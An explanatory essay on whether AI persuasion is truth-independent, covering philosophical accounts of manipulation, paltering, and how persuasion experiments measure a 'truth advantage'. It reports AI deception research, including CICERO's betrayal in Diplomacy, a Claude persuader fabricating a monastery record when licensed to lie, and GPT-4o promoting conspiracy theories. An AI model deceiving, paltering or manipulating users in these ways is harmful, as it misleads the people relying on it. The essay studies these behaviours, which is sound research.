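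That reply is hard to refute with examples, but Klenk has another objection. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman's behaviour was not manipulative, though the same behaviour would have been manipulative with a less alert buyer. Klenk worries that this view would encourage governments to train the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the people who practise it. Defenders could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but Klenk points out that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this.

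Hiddenness matters to truth-independence in a different way, because the persuader's indifference to the truth can be hidden even when the attempt to persuade is obvious. A jury that knows the barrister would argue either side can, and rationally should, discount what she says. But someone using a company's chatbot normally can't see its system prompt, so they may mistake the supplement seller's advocacy for neutral advice.

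### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Deception is then the kind of manipulation that targets beliefs. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example of a manipulator, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and jealousy out of proportion to the evidence.

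The trickery account explains why the agency's photograph seems acceptable. Smoking is dangerous, so fear of it is appropriate, but a similar photograph on a packet of harmless sweets would be manipulative. The account also explains what is wrong with the nurse's compliment, which frees the patient of a myth but also gives him an inflated opinion of himself.

On this account, whether the honest doctor manipulates her patients depends on whose standards determine that a belief is faulty. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, so the doctor doesn't manipulate them, because she thinks the belief she is passing on is true. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefer an objective standard. Her patients' belief is faulty by that standard, but she still doesn't manipulate them, because she isn't trying to give them a faulty belief.

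Pressure is the main difficulty for this account. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to such cases by arguing that people who yield to manipulative pressure make a different kind of mistake by acting against their better judgment. That may not fit Carola, who could reasonably decide that eating a bad lunch is better than risking Mark hurting himself.

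Because false beliefs count as faulty, this account gives truth a larger role than the others so far. But it concerns what the persuader is trying to do in each case. Suppose a model would convince people equally well of true and false claims, but a careful developer assigns it only true ones, which it supports with sound evidence. The model has a truth advantage of zero, but it doesn't trick anyone.

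### Not caring whether the reasons are good

Gorin thinks that even the trickery account misses some manipulators, because a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons. In his case *Trust Me*, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he spends that time giving sensible advice, making true and easily checked claims, and offering sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If the friend later reads his journal, she can reasonably conclude that he was manipulating her all along, although every belief he gave her was true and well supported.

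An experimenter who measured this man's truth advantage during those two months would find no cause for concern. The man resembles Barnes's assistant bot, whose accurate answers also earn trust that it could later exploit.

Gorin's explanation builds on a remark by the philosopher Claudia Mills that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin adds that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better. He later described manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" but need not interfere with the other person's reasoning.

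Klenk turns this idea into a definition. A person manipulates someone if and only if

1. they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. they disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

One of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. A marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating anyone if he chose the poster because it shows readers their reasons for taking the medicine, even if he doesn't care what happens to them. Klenk's account also covers Janice's father and Mark, who both use whatever gets results.

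Anyone who wants "manipulation" to be a criticism will find this definition too broad. It counts parents as manipulators if they get a toddler into bed by any means that works, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. It also seems to cover a job applicant who wears a good suit.

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter chooses his words for their effect and doesn't care whether they are true, though they may be. In Klenk's view, a manipulator is similarly careless about whether his methods reveal reasons.

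Klenk's account is the closest of the philosophical accounts to truth-independence by disposition. Both depend on what the persuader would have done if something had been different. Truth-independence depends on whether she would still have argued for the claim if it had been false, and Klenk's carelessness depends on whether she would still have used the method if it hadn't revealed any reasons. The nurse is careless but not truth-independent, because she would have used flattery or anything else that worked, but would have left the patient's belief alone if it had been true. A scrupulous barrister is truth-independent but not careless, because she will defend whichever side she gets, but may do it only by pointing the jury to real evidence in that side's favour.

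### Definitions written for AI

Most of these accounts depend on what the persuader wants, believes or cares about, and it isn't clear that a language model does any of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem with a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that increase purchases. The algorithm could easily end up using methods we would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. We might say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm doesn't literally manipulate anyone, or that the designers are at fault for taking too little care.

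El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question by classifying a model's outputs. Both of their categories cover outputs likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rationally persuasive outputs rely on "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", while manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

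They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. The supplement company's chatbot seems to meet both definitions at once, because the two trials it reports are relevant and accurately described but together misrepresent the evidence. Simon's distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) has the same problem. He says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them, but the chatbot's customers can inspect both trials and still be deceived.

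*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use, rather than offering a single definition, and explains why each is hard to measure.

- Incentives: a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have earned it more reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of what causes what during training and check whether any path from the system's outputs to its reward runs through the user's beliefs. It is often unclear what belongs in the diagram, and a system may have an incentive without acting on it.
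- Intent: a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One possible test is to change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence. There is no agreed method.
- Covertness: this is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, or say yes simply because somebody asked.
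- Harm: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Measuring this requires an estimate of how the person would have changed anyway, and people change all the time.

None of the four involves truth. A system could score high on all of them while telling people only true things, for instance by showing an anxious user many accurate crime reports to keep them on a website.

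Definitions of deception do refer to truth. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing people to hold false beliefs while pursuing "some outcome other than the truth". They chose this wording to avoid having to decide whether machines have beliefs or goals. A system counts as deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs and we can explain this by what its training rewarded, such as winning a game or pleasing users.

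Park and colleagues' main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Meta trained it partly on a "truthful" subset of its data and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. When they searched the game records, Park and colleagues found that CICERO, playing France, had agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. Once England trusted CICERO, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.

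Park and colleagues' definition also covers more mundane behaviour, such as models repeating common misconceptions (for example, that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis) because they learned to imitate human text rather than to be accurate. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), uses a definition that is narrower in one respect, since it requires the false beliefs to produce an outcome that benefits the system.

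Jones and Bergen argue that dropping intent entirely from the definition of deception makes it harder to distinguish a model that makes random mistakes from one whose falsehoods vary with its rewards or instructions. They call the second behavior "strategic deception", which requires that the model could produce the true answer under other instructions. Experimenters can test whether it could by changing the instructions, without settling whether the model intends anything.

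A system can be deceptive in Park and colleagues' sense and still have a large truth advantage. Suppose a model instructed to win every argument convinces people of 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Its truth advantage is 75 points, but it still regularly gives some people false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses the hidden-influence account, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It measures changes in users' beliefs to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can protect users. An honest explanation would also change beliefs, so a change in belief isn't itself evidence of manipulation. The influence in such an experiment is manipulative because researchers give the model a hidden objective beforehand.

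### The five cases compared

The table shows whether each of the five cases counts as manipulation on each account, or as deception on Park and colleagues' account. The last row shows whether the persuader is truth-independent by disposition. For the bypassing-reason account, the table uses the looser reading, because none of the cases would count as manipulation on the strict one.

| Account | Fear appeal | Honest error | Flattery | Selected facts | Barrister |
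|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes | Yes | If she thinks her client is lying |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | If the agency cares only that it works | No | Yes | Yes | If she uses whatever works |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | If the fear distorts judgment | No | Yes | Probably | Depends on her tactics |
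| Carroll and colleagues (covertness and harm only) | Open, helpful | Open, harmful | Covert, helpful | Covert, harmful | Open, harm varies |
| Deception (Park and colleagues) | No | No | Only about himself | Yes | When her side is wrong |
| Truth-independent by disposition | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Truth-independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The nurse manipulates her patient on all four philosophical accounts, but she would not have tried to talk him out of a true belief. The barrister would have argued the other side just as hard, but if she believes her client and relies only on real evidence, she is not a manipulator on any account in the table.

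Truth-independence by outcome isn't in the table because it is a property of a persuader's record over many claims, which a single case can't show. To find out whether the nurse's flattery has a truth advantage, we would have to test how well it works when she uses it to talk patients out of true beliefs. It might work just as well. The honest doctor has a truth advantage of zero across the claims she chooses to argue for, but nobody would call her a manipulator.

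Experimenters can measure truth-independence without deciding whether a model intended anything, whether a participant noticed the influence or whether a feeling of fear was proportionate. This is an advantage because philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and some, such as Shlomo Cohen, think that it has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

The measure doesn't capture whether a persuader used flattery, fear or lies to lead someone to a true belief, so a model's truth advantage, whether high or low, can't establish whether the model manipulates people.

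### How true statements mislead

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, differs from Frankfurt's bullshit because a palterer has to know which statements are true and say only those. The listener is misled only by what they infer from them.

In Gorin's case *Futile Treatment*, for example, a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, insists on a scarce treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do. She finds this too risky and declines. The statistic leaves out nothing about the odds, because if 10% die then 90% must survive, so it sways her through its wording. But she also wrongly believes that she could have had the treatment. The doctor never told her it was available, but she reasonably inferred this because he was discussing its risks with her.

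Listeners normally assume that a speaker has mentioned whatever matters most. They draw conclusions from that assumption as well as from the statements, so they can reach a false conclusion even when every statement is true.

The supplement company example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of a favourable result if a supplement works and a 20% chance if it does nothing. A customer starts 50% confident that this one works, and the chatbot describes two favourable trials. If she takes them to be all the evidence there is, each trial triples the odds that the supplement works. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and she becomes 90% confident.

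An unfavourable result has a 40% chance if the supplement works and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so each of the eight omitted trials would have halved the odds that it works, and together they divide those odds by 256. Given all ten trials, the odds are 9 to 256, so she should be about 3% confident that it works. The chatbot instead moved her from 50% to 90%, and someone who checked each of its sentences would find no mistakes.

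A customer would be harder to mislead if she knew that there were ten trials and that the company's policy is for the chatbot to describe two favourable ones whenever two exist. A supplement that works will almost always produce at least two favourable trials in ten, but one that does nothing will also produce them about 62% of the time. Hearing about two favourable trials should therefore raise her confidence that the supplement works only from 50% to about 62%.

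The same figures show how much requiring every statement to be true protects customers. If customers buy whenever they hear of two favourable trials, and the chatbot can't invent any, it will succeed almost every time with a supplement that works and 62% of the time with one that doesn't. This truth advantage of nearly 40 points exists only because the company sometimes has fewer than two favourable trials to cite. With thirty trials instead of ten, a useless supplement would produce at least two favourable results 99% of the time, and the truth advantage would fall to about one point. The more evidence there is on a subject, the easier it is for a well-informed persuader to support a false claim with true statements. This matters for language models because they have learned from a great deal of evidence on many subjects.

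Every explanation leaves things out, so nobody can avoid paltering by including everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. A better test for paltering is whether the omitted facts would have changed the listener's mind. A tutor who tells pupils that the supplement doesn't work, and skips the two favourable trials of the ten to save time, is not paltering by this test, because a pupil who later read all ten would have no reason to change their mind.

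## How a truth advantage is measured

To measure a model's truth advantage, experimenters collect questions with known answers and randomly assign the model to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. They then compare how far people moved towards the truth with how far they moved away from it. The same data can show a large truth advantage or none, depending on how the experimenters measure that movement.

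For example, researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz in February 2025. Some took the quiz alone, while others discussed each question by text with a partner who was trying to influence their answer. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers later ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model.

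### The experiment step by step

The researchers assembled 54 questions, each with two possible answers. Eighteen were trivia, such as whether Beagle was the name of Charles Darwin's ship. Eighteen paired the right answer with an invented one. For instance, one asked whether the Incan or the made-up "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The other eighteen were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

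Questions with two possible answers help make the comparison fair, because the persuader argues about the same topic whichever side it is assigned. Half of the trivia items were true statements and half were false, so a persuader that was just better at arguing for statements than against them would not seem to have a truth advantage.

Most experiments next ask participants what they believe, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing these answers with later ones makes the estimate more precise, but being asked twice may make people want to look consistent. The quiz had no such question, so it used a control group of 180 people who took the quiz alone to estimate how the others would have answered without a partner. Everyone rated their confidence in their final answers.

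Each quiz taker answered ten questions. For each question, the persuader received the right answer (or, for forecasts, the recent trend) and an instruction to argue for or against it. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be helping or misleading them, but not which. Each side had to write at least two messages within three minutes.

Claude's system prompt described the exercise as a role-playing game that the quiz taker had consented to. It allowed Claude to lie and forbade it to reveal which side it was on. In one conversation, Claude had to convince the quiz taker that Luther was the *first* name of the man who began the German Reformation. When asked which documents showed this, Claude cited a monastery register that supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther".

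The fifty most accurate quiz takers with a partner and the fifty most persuasive human persuaders each won £10, twice the fee for taking part.

The last step is to compare these answers with the control group's. This comparison had a weakness because people with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while people on their own could move on after 20 seconds. The extra time alone might have improved people's answers. If it did, the control group's score was too low a baseline, which would make Claude look better at promoting right answers and worse at promoting wrong ones than it was.

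An active control group avoids this problem because its members have a similar conversation without the persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The experiments were about British policy proposals, which have no correct answer, so they can't show a truth advantage, but they involved many of the same measurement problems.

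### What the quiz found

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the corresponding figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

Claude's partners also reported higher confidence, averaging 78.9% compared with 66.5% for people on their own. But their accuracy, averaged over the two directions, was about 69%, slightly below the control group's.

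The researchers also calculated a compliance rate, the share of answers that matched what the persuader argued for. Claude's rate was 88.6% when it argued for right answers and 45.7% when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders' rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, so Claude's lead was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 points for wrong ones.

Claude's overall compliance rate started the quiz about 13 points above the humans' and fell by about one point with each further question, while theirs held steady. Quiz takers may have caught Claude in a lie and begun to discount what it told them, or they may have tired of its style, which was more repetitive than the humans'. Suspicion of AI alone doesn't seem to explain the fall. About half of the people with human partners wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they did not become significantly less willing to accept wrong answers as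 the quiz went on, though the group was small. If Claude's compliance rate fell more steeply for wrong answers than for right ones, a ten-question quiz would show a larger truth advantage than a one-question quiz.

The DeepSeek follow-up, with 559 new participants, replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. On the trivia and invented-answer questions, which both experiments used, DeepSeek's compliance rates were 91.9% for right answers and 34.7% for wrong ones, compared with 94.0% and 40.0% for Claude. DeepSeek did better than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek.

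### Two answer keys

Claude's compliance rate of 88.6% differs from the accuracy of 82.4% because of the forecasting questions. On the other questions, someone who accepts an argument for the right answer also gets the question right, so the two measures match. Nobody yet knew how the forecasts would turn out, so the researchers scored compliance by whether people's answers followed the trend of the previous two weeks. They scored accuracy later, once the outcomes were known.

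The trend continued for only 14 of the 18 forecasts, so people could follow it, count as compliant and still be wrong. If they followed it equally often whether or not it continued, this would account for about four of the six points. Some of the rest may be because Claude was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as the correct forecast, and that was not necessarily the trend.

Claude's two accuracy figures can be compared with the control group's 70.2% because all three use the same answer key. The 88.6% uses a different key, so subtracting 70.2% from it would not give a meaningful difference.

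### How the statistic decides the verdict

The table gives four ways to compare a persuader's success with right and wrong answers. The last three use accuracy.

| Measure | Claude, right answers | Claude, wrong answers | Humans, right answers | Humans, wrong answers | Claude did better with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 88.6% | 45.7% | 85.1% | 35.4% | Right answers, by a lot |
| Shift from control group | 12.2 points | 15.1 points | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | Wrong answers, slightly |
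| Shift as a share of the room available | 41% | 22% | 26% | 11% | Right answers |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.35 | Neither, roughly |

Claude's truth advantage, measured by compliance rate, is 43 points, but most of that gap reflects what the quiz takers already knew. People answering on their own chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time, so a partner who wrote nothing would have had a truth advantage of about 40 points.

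Compliance rates are still the right figures for working out how many people will leave a conversation with a false belief, and how much someone's final answer is worth as evidence. They can also be used to compare two persuaders on the same questions, because what the audience already knew affects both.

The shift in percentage points measures how many answers changed. For every 100 questions, Claude produced about 12 extra right answers when it argued for the truth and 15 extra wrong ones when it argued against it. These numbers would be useful to a regulator who wants to know how much harm or good a model does. They are a less fair measure of the persuader's skill, because only 29.8% of answers could change from wrong to right, while 70.2% could change from right to wrong.

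Dividing each shift by the share of answers that could have shifted that way adjusts for this. Claude corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2/29.8) and changed 22% of those that would have been right to wrong ones (15.1/70.2). This is a good measure if the people who would have been wrong were as sure of their answers as the people who would have been right, but in a quiz they probably weren't.

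If instead everyone either knows the answer or tosses a coin, then for 70.2% to be right, about 40% must know and 60% must guess, half of them correctly. If Claude could sway only the guessers, it corrected 41% of those who guessed wrong and misled 51% of those who guessed right, so it was more persuasive for false answers than for true ones.

The fourth measure uses odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. People on their own had odds of 2.36 to 1. Claude roughly doubled the odds to 4.68 to 1 when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them to 1.23 to 1 when it argued against it. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds. They turn multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting, so the two shifts become a rise of 0.69 and a fall of 0.65.

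Log-odds suit an argument that works like evidence of fixed strength, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever a listener starts. Moving someone from 90% to 95% takes about as much evidence as moving them from 50% to 68%, although the first shift is only 5 points and the second is 18. Log-odds are probably the best of the four measures for judging whether Claude argued equally *well* for both sides, but they can mislead when the data combine easy and hard questions, as the quiz's did.

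Odds can also make a result sound more impressive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debates where one side did better. It also reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement, which is the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%.

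All four measures in the table are averages, which can hide differences in how belief change is distributed. Costello and colleagues found similar average shifts from arguing for and against conspiracy theories, but arguing against them produced more than twice as many shifts of 40 points or more. If people act only once they are nearly certain, a difference like that could matter more than the average. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from a language model. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved part of the way back, which a single question at the end would not have shown.

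### Where people start, and which claims they hear about

Excluding the quiz's easy questions turned a three-point advantage for falsehood into a four-point advantage for truth. The researchers removed twelve questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own. The shift Claude caused towards right answers then grew from 12.2 to 15.3 points, and the shift towards wrong answers shrank from 15.1 to 10.9.

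If participants saw every question equally often, these figures imply that Claude raised accuracy on the twelve easy questions by only about 1 point when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by about 30 when it argued for incorrect ones. This is a ceiling effect, because accuracy on these questions was already so high that it could hardly rise further. The drop also shows that Claude talked people out of answers they knew, contrary to the assumption that it could sway only people who were guessing.

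Leaving out the forecasts changes the log-odds result. On the remaining trivia and invented-answer questions, the control group seems to have been right about 80% of the time. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 4 when it argued for the truth and divided them by about 2.6 when it argued against it. So the near-tie in the table came from mixing these questions with forecasts, on which the control group did little better than chance.

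Experimenters can avoid much of this trouble by choosing claims that people are unsure about. If everyone starts at 50%, and a model can raise their belief to 70% whether the claim is true or false, the truth advantage is zero on all four measures. Costello and colleagues came close to this by asking each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. In their first experiment, the average starting belief was 55 out of 100. However, results obtained this way may not apply to people with firm opinions.

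Moore and colleagues had the model support a statement if the participant's first answer was 50 or below, and oppose it otherwise. This guarantees participants plenty of room to move toward the model's side, but it would be a poor way to measure a truth advantage. The model would mostly argue for true claims with people who were wrong and for false claims with people who were right, and those groups may differ in how easily they change their minds.

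It also makes some chance variation look like successful persuasion, because people who happen to give an unusually high first answer tend to give a lower one next time. A control group can show how much of the change comes from this. In Moore and colleagues' control group, people rated a statement about a topic such as social media before and after a conversation about whether dogs are better than cats.

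Differences in people's initial views can also distort comparisons between persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outdid human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement, but by only 3.7 points among those who began with relatively high agreement. They suggest that the second group may have had less room to increase its agreement. Similarly, if people in an experiment already lean towards the true claims, a model could appear less persuasive when it argues for those claims.

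Even when people start with the same beliefs, some falsehoods are easier to defend than others. For example, a quiz taker who has looked at a map of the Pacific may know that "New Tasmania" isn't a country. A wrong answer based on a common misconception would probably have been easier to defend. A quiz full of absurd falsehoods will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

The warning that a partner might lie probably had a similar effect. Ordinary chatbot users get no such warning, so the quiz may have underestimated how often Claude could mislead people. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that researchers should ask participants before the conversation what they think a chatbot is and whose interests it serves. In transcripts of an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, they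 found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. Ratings taken before and after the conversation would show that these people resisted persuasion, but not why.

### Whether the model tried

A model might do worse with false claims because it tries less often to persuade people of them. Suppose it can shift people by 20 points in either direction, but it tries every time it has a true claim and only 60% of the time when it has a false one. If it has no effect when it doesn't try, the average shifts will be 20 and 12 points, and the 8-point truth advantage will come entirely from the model's propensity to persuade.

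To check for this, Costello and colleagues had another language model read each conversation and judge whether the chatbot had argued for its assigned side. In their first experiment, it had done so in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory and 98% of those where it was supposed to refute one, so effort probably explains little of any difference between the two.

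When a model often refuses, analysts have to decide whether to include the refusals. Including them shows what would happen if somebody deployed the model with those instructions. Excluding them gives a better idea of the model's ability to persuade, but it can undermine the random assignment. If a model refuses to defend only the wildest falsehoods, for example, the remaining ones would be easier to defend than the full set. Costello and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction.

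Counting how often a model tries to persuade doesn't show whether it makes a weak case on purpose. Comparing the length and information density of its messages for true and false claims gives some indication, but it isn't conclusive, since a model may cite less evidence for a false claim simply because less exists.

### Politeness, fading and dropout

Participants may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one, which psychologists call a demand effect. If a demand effect adds 5 points for both true and false claims, real shifts of 10 and 2 points will be measured as 15 and 7. The difference is still 8 points, but the shift for true claims looks about twice as large as the shift for false ones, when it is really five times as large.

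The quiz paid participants for right answers, which discourages them from agreeing just to be polite. It is harder to reward honest belief ratings, since only the participant knows what they believe. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are not a serious problem in online experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, which they had not planned when they registered the experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. That argument is good for the 1.9 points that remained but weaker for the 11 that disappeared, which could have been real changes of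 mind that faded, answers given out of politeness, or some of each.

A truth advantage might grow over time, as people come across evidence that supports the true beliefs and undermines the false ones. This is hard to test because ethics more or less requires researchers to correct the false beliefs they create. The quiz researchers told participants the right answers at the end, and Costello and colleagues corrected their model's false claims. As a result, nobody can measure months later how many of the false beliefs would have lasted without the corrections.

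People who leave before the final question can also bias the result, for instance if those who spot a lie are more likely to quit. In two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, dropout differed between the groups. They used Lee bounds, which recalculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about which additional people stayed in the group with less dropout. The AI still outperformed the human persuaders under both assumptions.

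### When "no significant difference" means equal

Claude moved people 2.8 points further towards wrong answers than towards right ones (the small mismatch with the table is due to rounding). The p-value was 0.15, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if there were no real difference. By convention that isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the effects were equal, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real difference.

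The 95% confidence interval is more informative. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The published test implies an interval from about 7 points in favour of falsehood to 1 point in favour of truth.

Even that range is too narrow. The test's result matches a calculation that treats the control group's 70.2% as exact, but that figure is an average over 180 people and could easily be off by a point or two. If it is one point too high, the shift towards right answers looks one point too small and the shift towards wrong answers one point too large, so the difference between them is off by two points. Allowing for this widens the interval to run from roughly 9 points in favour of falsehood to 4 in favour of truth, assuming that the averages for the two directions vary independently.

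The control group contributes most of this uncertainty, so enlarging it would help most. Recruiting 540 more people would quadruple the control group and reduce the margin of error from about 6.6 points to 4.7. Quadrupling the number of people who talked to Claude would take over 1,000 more recruits and reduce the margin only to 5.6.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that two effects are equal or nearly equal. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least 5 points in favour of truth and that it is at least 5 points in favour of falsehood. If the data rule out both, the effects are equivalent to within 5 points. In practice, researchers check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The quiz results fail this test, with or without the correction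 for the control group.

Researchers can also use the interval to find the narrowest range that would pass, which gives an equivalence bound. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points between the effects of promoting and refuting conspiracy theories, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0. The bound is 4.0 points, the end of the interval further from zero. Since the effects were 12 to 14 points, the data rule out a large truth advantage, but one effect could still be a quarter or a third bigger than the other.

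Hackenburg and colleagues give a more precise example, though it compares two persuaders rather than true and false claims. They limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and compared it with expert debaters who had trained against the unrestricted version. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The debaters' effect was nearly 10 points, so an interval this narrow is good evidence that the two were about equally persuasive.

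These intervals mostly account for chance in which people took part, and less for chance in which claims the researchers picked. In the quiz, leaving out twelve questions moved the truth advantage by about 7 points, more than the published test's margin of error. An experiment needs many claims as well as many people to show truth-independence in general.

For an equivalence test to be informative, the model must also have clearly moved people in both directions, by much more than the margin the researchers chose. A model that persuades nobody will pass easily if the sample is large enough, and so will a persuasive model if researchers wait until its effects have faded before measuring them.

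## What experiments find when models argue for true and for false claims

In their first study, Costello and colleagues had 1,092 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory with a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed. When the model argued for the theory, average belief in it rose by 13.6 points out of 100. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. The increase was 1.53 points larger than the decrease, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01.

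Later experiments on reasoning puzzles did find that arguments for true claims persuaded people more than arguments for false ones, but mainly when people were already sure of their answer. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

A language model checked that participants were unsure about the conspiracy theories they had named. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and election fraud. The researchers kept only people who gave their theory a 25% to 75% chance of being true, then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against it. The system prompt allowed the chatbot to lie and invent evidence. Each participant could send at most ten messages.

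Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and belief again moved by similar amounts in both directions. The safeguards evidently did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories on request. Study 4 tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Costello and colleagues report no consistent truth advantage across the models, though GPT-5.2, which they also tested, almost always refused to promote the theories. This finding is weaker than Study 1's narrow interval, because some models could still be more persuasive when arguing for true claims.

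The chatbot made less accurate claims when it promoted a theory, but this didn't seem to make it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues had an AI system with web search rate the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100. In Study 2, claims averaged 89 when the chatbot argued against a theory and 77 when it argued for one. In Study 1, the averages were 79 and 70, and about a fifth of the claims made for the theories scored below 40, twice the share among claims made against them.

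But most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate. Among conversations promoting the theories, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2. A chatbot arguing that the CIA killed Kennedy can select from real evidence, as the supplement company's chatbot can. In Study 3, the model was told to use only accurate claims, which made its case for the theories less persuasive but not ineffective.

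Participants also seem to have preferred the chatbot that misled them. In Studies 1 and 2, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative than the chatbot that argued against their theory. Their trust in AI also rose more. A sentence in the paper about the ratings pooled across studies conflicts with these separate results, but the abstract agrees with them. If these results are right, people can't judge whether a conversation was honest by how helpful it felt.

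The refuting half of Study 1 repeats a well-known earlier experiment. In 2024, Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%. *Science* has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistencies in how the researchers applied their screening criteria and problems with the public dataset that made some figures hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say that their findings hold in a reanalysis. Costello also led Study 1, but it doesn't depend on that dataset. Its participants' average belief fell by 12.1 points from about 55, or 22%.

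### Differences behind the equal averages

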